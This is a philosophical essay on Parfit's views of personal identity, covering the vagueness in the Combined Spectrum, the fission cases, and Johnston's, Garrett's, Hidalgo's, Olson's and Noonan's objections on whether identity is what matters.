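Parfit's own view may also imply a sharp borderline. He holds that in the middle of the spectrum there is no answer to whether the person survives. If that middle zone begins at a particular operation, then a few cells separate definite survival from a case with no answer, which is nearly as hard to believe as the borderline he rejected.

Parfit could say that the edge of the middle zone is also blurred, but then the blurred edge has edges of its own. Pollock supposes that the middle zone covers *n* operations and that each new blurred zone is smaller than the last by a factor of *x*, so their widths are *n*, *n/x*, *n/x²* and so on. If the first covers 1,000 operations and *x* is 10, the next three cover 100, 10 and 1. The zones soon become so narrow that they hardly separate the cases on either side.

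In 1993, Parfit admitted that he did not know how to solve this problem, but he was sure it could not show that there are no borderline cases. He was right about that, because the same problem arises for heaps and colours, and few people conclude that every pile must either be a heap or not be one.

In the thesis *Death by Redescription*, Pollock (2022) draws a more radical conclusion, that it is always an empty question whether a person persists. If reductionism is true, once we know the physical and psychological facts, saying that the person survived adds nothing. This is as true when someone trims their fingernails as in operation 50. Pollock says that we can go on describing people as surviving, but that we could equally well describe each life as a series of people who each exist for only a moment.

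I don't think this follows. A question can have a definite answer even if the answer adds no further fact. It is unclear whether Crusoe is a bachelor, but it is clear that a married man is not, since no ordinary meaning of the word includes him. Similarly, every ordinary meaning of "same person" allows people to survive trimming their fingernails. Pollock's conclusion depends on also allowing a meaning on which nobody lasts longer than a moment. Pollock admits that this revises how we speak, but argues that it would still serve many of our purposes. Parfit can agree that survival is never a further fact and still say the answer is "yes" at the near end of the spectrum.

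### From vagueness back to souls

Parfit reasons that since there are no souls, identity can be indeterminate. Anyone convinced by the argument from future pain can instead conclude that there must be souls, since identity can't be indeterminate. The teaching handout from Pomona College ends its version of the argument with the question of whether to believe in souls.

Howard Robinson, who is not the Robinson who criticised Johnston, also argues from vagueness to an immaterial self, but by a different route. Zimmerman reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

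1. Brains and human bodies are vague objects, with no exact boundaries.
2. Vague objects like these exist only because minds apply concepts to the world.
3. So if we were brains or bodies, we would exist only because minds had applied concepts to us.
4. But those minds would need other minds to apply concepts to them, and so on for ever.
5. So we are not brains or bodies.

Zimmerman also believes that we are immaterial, and has his own argument from vagueness for it. But he thinks materialists can reasonably resist this one, and his simplest objection is to premise 2. A pattern in the world could exist without a mind to notice it. A boulder had blurred edges long before anyone had the concept of a boulder, and a brain could be like that too. If so, the brain's blurred edges don't stop it from being a person, unless we already have some other reason to think a person can't have them.

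## Whether indeterminate identity makes identity unimportant

Suppose Parfit is right that there is no answer to whether the person who wakes up after operation 50 is him. It doesn't follow that identity is unimportant, because the Combined Spectrum weakens identity and Relation R together.

Suppose the patient will wake up with a bad headache, and Parfit can pay now for a painkiller. Someone who thinks identity matters could say that Parfit has some reason to pay, but less than usual, because it isn't definitely true that he will have the headache. Someone who thinks Relation R matters could give the same advice, because the patient will have only half of Parfit's memories and habits. We can't use the case to decide which of them is right. Similarly, nobody could find out whether the caffeine or the sugar in a drink keeps them awake by watering it down, because that dilutes both.

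Suppose that after two of the middle operations, 40 and 60, there is no answer to whether the patient is Parfit. Parfit would still prefer operation 40, which preserves more of his memories, so something seems to matter besides whether the answer is yes or no. But someone who thinks identity matters can reply that "same person" has many possible precise meanings, and that the patient is Parfit on more of them after operation 40. Parfit might also prefer to keep more of his memories for a reason unrelated to survival, just as people would rather lose one finger than two.

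### Fission

In fission, surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a new body, and two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up with his memories and character. Relation R holds at full strength between Parfit and each of them, but identity seems to fail.

Parfit would have survived as Lefty if the surgeons had destroyed the right half of his brain and transplanted only the left, since people have survived losing the use of half their brain. In fission, he can't be both Lefty and Righty, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. But his relation to Lefty is the same as it would have been if Righty had never woken up. So Parfit concludes that this relation contains everything that matters, even though it isn't identity.

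He compares this to a community where all children are twins and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. People think it is very important to have a twin. Then some mothers start having triplets. The triplets don't have twins, but only because each has two siblings instead of one, and they suffer no damage. What mattered was having at least one sibling.

Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit assumes Relation R matters, which is part of what he wants to prove. Parfit replied in 1993 that he needs only the premise that his relation to each of the two people contains what matters, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who thinks that only the survival of enough of the brain matters could accept this premise.

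Brueckner also thought Parfit's use of indeterminacy was circular, because Parfit seemed to rely on the importance of identity when arguing that identity is indeterminate. But Parfit's conclusion doesn't depend on indeterminacy. Perhaps there is no answer to whether he would be Lefty or Righty, or perhaps he would definitely be neither. Either way, it isn't true that he would be Lefty, yet his relation to Lefty contains what matters.

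### Johnston's reply about fission

Johnston thinks it makes a great difference whether identity is indeterminate or definitely absent. In *Fission and the Facts* (1989), he presented fission as a paradox. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, lists five beliefs that Johnston thought work well in everyday life:

- People are wholly material.
- Whether someone survives doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else.
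- Nobody is in two separate places at once.
- Two people are never in exactly the same place at the same time.
- Two independently working bodies never make up one person.

If Parfit would survive as Lefty when only the left half of his brain is transplanted, these beliefs can't all be true in fission. Johnston saw no good reason to give up one rather than another, and concluded that there is no fact about who is who.

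In *Reasons and Reductionism* (1992), Johnston granted that he wouldn't make a significant sacrifice to ensure that only one half of his brain survived the transplant, even though he thought he would definitely survive only in that case. But he argued that our ordinary concern for our own futures presupposes that there will be a definite answer about who we will be, and that only one person will carry on our lives. Since fission violates both presuppositions, this concern "neither determinately applies nor determinately fails to apply". Extending this concern to Lefty and Righty is then reasonable, but it doesn't follow that identity is unimportant in ordinary life.

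Suppose a country that owes money splits in two. Neither new country is clearly the old one, but we can reasonably expect both to help repay the debt. This doesn't show that it has never mattered which country borrowed the money.

Johnston's argument is about fission, but it can also be applied to operation 50. Only one person wakes up, so the only presupposition that fails is that there is a definite answer to whether that person is Parfit. Parfit might reasonably have some concern for the patient and pay for the painkiller. He would have less reason for full concern than in fission, because the patient has only half of his memories, whereas Lefty and Righty each have all of them. On this view, he could conclude nothing from his attitude to operation 50 about how to think of an ordinary night's sleep, after which he will definitely be the person who wakes up.

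Parfit found Johnston's distinction implausible. If it would matter greatly that he was definitely dead, he asked, why wouldn't it matter that he was not definitely alive? Johnston can reply that our concern for ourselves doesn't settle what to think when there is no definite answer, but this reply relies on his claim about what that concern presupposes.

Garrett objects that Johnston needs to show that having a single successor is a condition of special concern and doesn't just happen to accompany it. Everyone you have cared about in this way may have had only one future self, but they have also all lived on Earth, and nobody thinks the concern requires that. It is trivially true that you can have special concern only for yourself if the term means concern for oneself, but if it means strong concern, people plainly have it for others.

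Garrett also argues that Johnston contradicts one of his own five beliefs. On Johnston's view, Parfit would definitely be Lefty if Righty never woke up, but would not definitely be Lefty if Righty did. So whether Parfit definitely survives as Lefty depends on what happens to someone else, which that belief rules out.

Lopsided fission is another difficulty. Suppose the right half of a man's brain carries nearly all his memories and character, while the left half supports only the mental life of a four-year-old. If the halves are separated, two people result: Righty, who has the right half, and Lefty, who has the left. Garrett thinks the man would be Righty, because Righty is by far the better candidate, but that he would have been Lefty if Righty had never existed. The question of which person he is seems to have a definite answer, although both continue his mental life.

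Garrett's last objection to calling fission indeterminate is that something is usually missing when it is unclear whether a thing has survived, whereas in fission everything is present twice. This objection doesn't apply to operation 50, where much of Parfit's body and mind is missing. The Combined Spectrum is therefore a better example of indeterminacy than fission, although it is a worse test of what matters.

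Johnston later gave a different account of fission in *Surviving Death* (2010). According to Kowalczyk's *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022), he came to think that the patient survives as both Lefty and Righty, much as the tiger survives in both Bengal and Sumatra. Most of Weaver and Turri's participants said something similar about Derek. If this view is right, identity doesn't fail in fission, and the case can't show that something else matters instead.

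Even if Johnston is wrong about that, he and Parfit disagree about the single transplant. Parfit says his relation to Lefty is the same in both operations, so it must matter equally in both. Johnston can agree that the relation is the same but say that it matters in the single transplant because it amounts to Parfit's survival.

### The Argument from Below and the Argument from Above

Parfit's Argument from Below is meant to rule out that answer. He argues that if identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity, then only those continuities can matter in themselves. The Combined Spectrum helps this argument by supporting its reductionist premise.

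Parfit gives the example of someone who has become irreversibly unconscious. Her heart still beats and her other organs still work, and her being alive just consists in facts like these. If it isn't good for her or anyone else that her organs still work, Parfit thinks it doesn't matter that she is still alive.

Johnston reasons in the opposite direction. On his Argument from Above, if it matters that a person is alive, then it matters that her heart is beating, because that keeps her alive. Similarly, the survival of Parfit's brain may not matter in itself, but it matters if he needs his brain in order to survive.

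Kowalczyk gives an example in Johnston's favour. Suppose scientists discovered that pain is the firing of one kind of nerve fibre, and that a slightly thicker kind of fibre causes no pain. Nobody cares about the thickness of nerve fibres for its own sake. But after this discovery, we would care very much which kind was firing, and we wouldn't conclude that pain had never mattered.

Johnston also argued that the Argument from Below proves far too much:

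1. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves.
2. If physicalism is true, all facts just consist in facts about fundamental particles.
3. Facts about particles don't matter in themselves.
4. So if physicalism is true, nothing matters.

Johnston rejected premise 1 because this conclusion is absurd. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, offers the analogy of a painting, which can be valuable in itself even though its paint and canvas are not.

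Johnston made this argument in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves*, an essay in the 1997 collection *Reading Parfit*. Parfit's reply had appeared two years earlier. Merricks (1999), in a review of the book, explains that its editor, Jonathan Dancy, had planned to include Parfit's responses but eventually gave up. The plan delayed the book so much that its essays were five or six years old when it appeared.

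### Parfit's restriction to conceptual facts

In his 1995 reply, Parfit restricted premise 1 to cases where the higher-level fact is "merely conceptual", meaning that anyone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the relevant concept could work out the higher-level fact. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells you there is a copse there, you learn only that people can call those trees a copse. But someone who knew how every particle in a woman's body moved, and who understood all our concepts, still couldn't work out everything about her. So the restricted premise doesn't imply that only particles could matter.

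Parfit made the same reply in *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007). He added, in a passage that Hidalgo quotes, that we need chemistry, biology, neurophysiology and psychology as well as physics to understand the world. This explains why his principle doesn't apply to particles, but gives no new reason to think the principle applies to persons.

Parfit's main example is the head transplant. Suppose he is partly paralysed, his twin brother is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons can put Parfit's head on his brother's healthy body. Someone who thinks people go where their bodies go will say that Parfit would die. But this death would consist only in his getting a new body below the neck. If we thought he would survive, we would regard the new body much as we regard a new kidney. Parfit concludes that his death wouldn't be terrible, since replacing the body isn't terrible in itself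 and his death involves nothing more.

Most people would object that he should have the operation because he *would* survive it. Parfit agrees that this is the best description, so he offers another case. All his brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them in one of two ways. They can do a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of his brain and putting in a healthy copy of that part. Or they can remove all the parts first and then put in all the copies. If survival requires the same brain, he survives the hundred operations but not the single replacement. Yet he ends up with the same new cells either way, and only the order of the removals and insertions differs. Parfit thinks this order can't matter in itself, so it can't matter that in one case he would cease to exist.

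Johnston can say that the order matters because it decides whether Parfit survives. Parfit replies that this treats language as more important than reality. Someone crossing the Channel may know exactly how sea-sick he will feel and still wonder whether the feeling counts as "pain". It matters how he will feel, but not whether the word applies. Parfit thinks that once he knows what the surgeons will do, asking whether he will survive is like asking whether sea-sickness is pain.

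The brain-cell case is Parfit's best example, because it's very hard to believe that the order of removal is a matter of life and death. But someone who shares this reaction could instead conclude that he survives both operations. The example then shows only that a particular theory of survival is wrong.

Kowalczyk questions whether reductionism makes facts about persons a matter of language. We would still be persons if we used the word "person" for cabbages instead of for ourselves. He describes Johnston as defending a middle position, on which persons are neither souls nor fictions we create with words. On this view, facts about persons depend on facts about cells and memories but are ordinary facts over and above them. Johnston wrote in *Reasons and Reductionism* that when our practical concerns survive criticism, the boundaries they mark are as "deep" as anything ever gets.

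Merricks traces part of the dispute to the words "consists in". Johnston took Parfit to mean only that identity supervenes on physical and psychological facts, so that two cases can't differ in who survives unless they differ in those facts. Parfit meant a closer, partly conceptual connection. Supervenience alone wouldn't support the Argument from Below, since a painting's beauty could supervene on its paint and still matter in itself.

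### Whether reductionism is a conceptual truth

In *Surviving Death*, Johnston answered that reflecting on our concepts can't show that reductionism is true. Hidalgo agrees, and points out that Parfit himself rejected souls because we lack evidence for them, such as accurate memories of past lives. So reductionism seems to be partly an empirical discovery, and Hidalgo concludes that Parfit's restricted principle doesn't apply to personal identity.

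This is too quick. Parfit said that the facts about continuity would let us work out the facts about persons if we understood the concept of a person and weren't mistaken about what kind of thing a person is. Evidence against souls could correct such a mistake, and there might then be nothing else to discover. Similarly, we need evidence to show that a copse contains no forest spirit, but someone who knows this and knows all about the trees needs no further evidence that the copse is there.

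Even if we rule out souls, there may be more to discover about what we are. People understood the word "water" long before chemists found out what water is, and they couldn't have found out by reflecting on the word. Johnston thinks that what we essentially are is also a theoretical and empirical matter. If so, someone could understand the word "person" and know every fact about Parfit's cells and memories, but still not know whether he would survive. Parfit's restriction works only if our concept of a person leaves less to discover than the concept of water did.

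### The Buddhist defence

Hidalgo thinks reductionists can avoid the problem by adopting a more radical view from Buddhist philosophy, as the philosopher Mark Siderits interprets it. On this view, things made of parts don't ultimately exist. A whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. But if it is distinct from them, it seems to get all its properties from them, so we don't need to suppose that it exists as well.

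In Hidalgo's view, persons are useful fictions because they are made of parts. People who think of their future selves as themselves look after their health and save for retirement, which prevents suffering. He argues that this is the only reason to care about personal identity, so identity isn't important in itself. He also thinks that his view of persons explains what happens in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, since the idea of a person is a convention with vague boundaries, like the boundary between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

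Johnston's argument about particles doesn't apply to this view, because its defenders don't rely on the principle that only lower-level facts matter. Since they deny that wholes ultimately exist, they deny that facts about wholes consist in facts about parts. They still need something that matters at the lowest level. Hidalgo says that the ultimate parts of reality include particular qualities such as painfulness, and that pain is bad whether or not persons exist.

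This defence has serious drawbacks. It denies that tables and laptops ultimately exist, and although it supports Parfit's claim that identity is unimportant, it gives up much of what he wanted to put in identity's place. Hidalgo says that what matters in itself is suffering and pleasure, no matter whose they are. If so, Relation R doesn't matter in itself either. Parfit thought he had a special reason to care about Lefty and Righty because their lives would continue his. On Hidalgo's view, their pain ultimately matters no more to Parfit than a stranger's.

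### Olson's and Noonan's objections

Olson (2019) denies that the unimportance of identity follows from reductionism. In *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, he argues that Parfit's main arguments depend on the much more controversial assumption that there are far more material things than we ordinarily recognise. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, explains that on this assumption every matter-filled region of space and time contains a thing that exactly fits it.

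If so, two things occupy Parfit's body before fission. One continues as Lefty and the other as Righty, like two bus routes that share a street before separating. Someone therefore survives fission on each side, even if that someone isn't Parfit.

Olson distinguishes two conclusions that Parfit might draw. The strong one is that what matters is only psychological continuity, never anyone's survival. The weak one is that what matters is always that someone survives, though that person needn't be you and could be someone who now shares your body. Parfit wanted the strong conclusion. But if someone always survives fission, the case can't show that continuity would matter without survival.

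Noonan reaches the same result without assuming that so many material things exist. He argues that people don't stop existing unless something happens to them. A man can become a widower because his wife dies far away, but he can't die just because something happens to someone else. If only the left half of Parfit's brain were transplanted, someone would survive the operation. Successfully transplanting the right half as well would do nothing to the person with the left half, so someone must survive fission too.

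Garrett would reject Noonan's principle. Suppose workers gradually replace all the planks of a ship and use the old planks to build another. Garrett thinks the repaired ship is the original, but that the ship built from the old planks would have been the original if nobody had put in new ones. If he is right about ships, whether something survives can depend on whether it has a rival, and it would be less surprising if this were also true of people. Noonan thinks neither ships nor people can cease to exist in this way.
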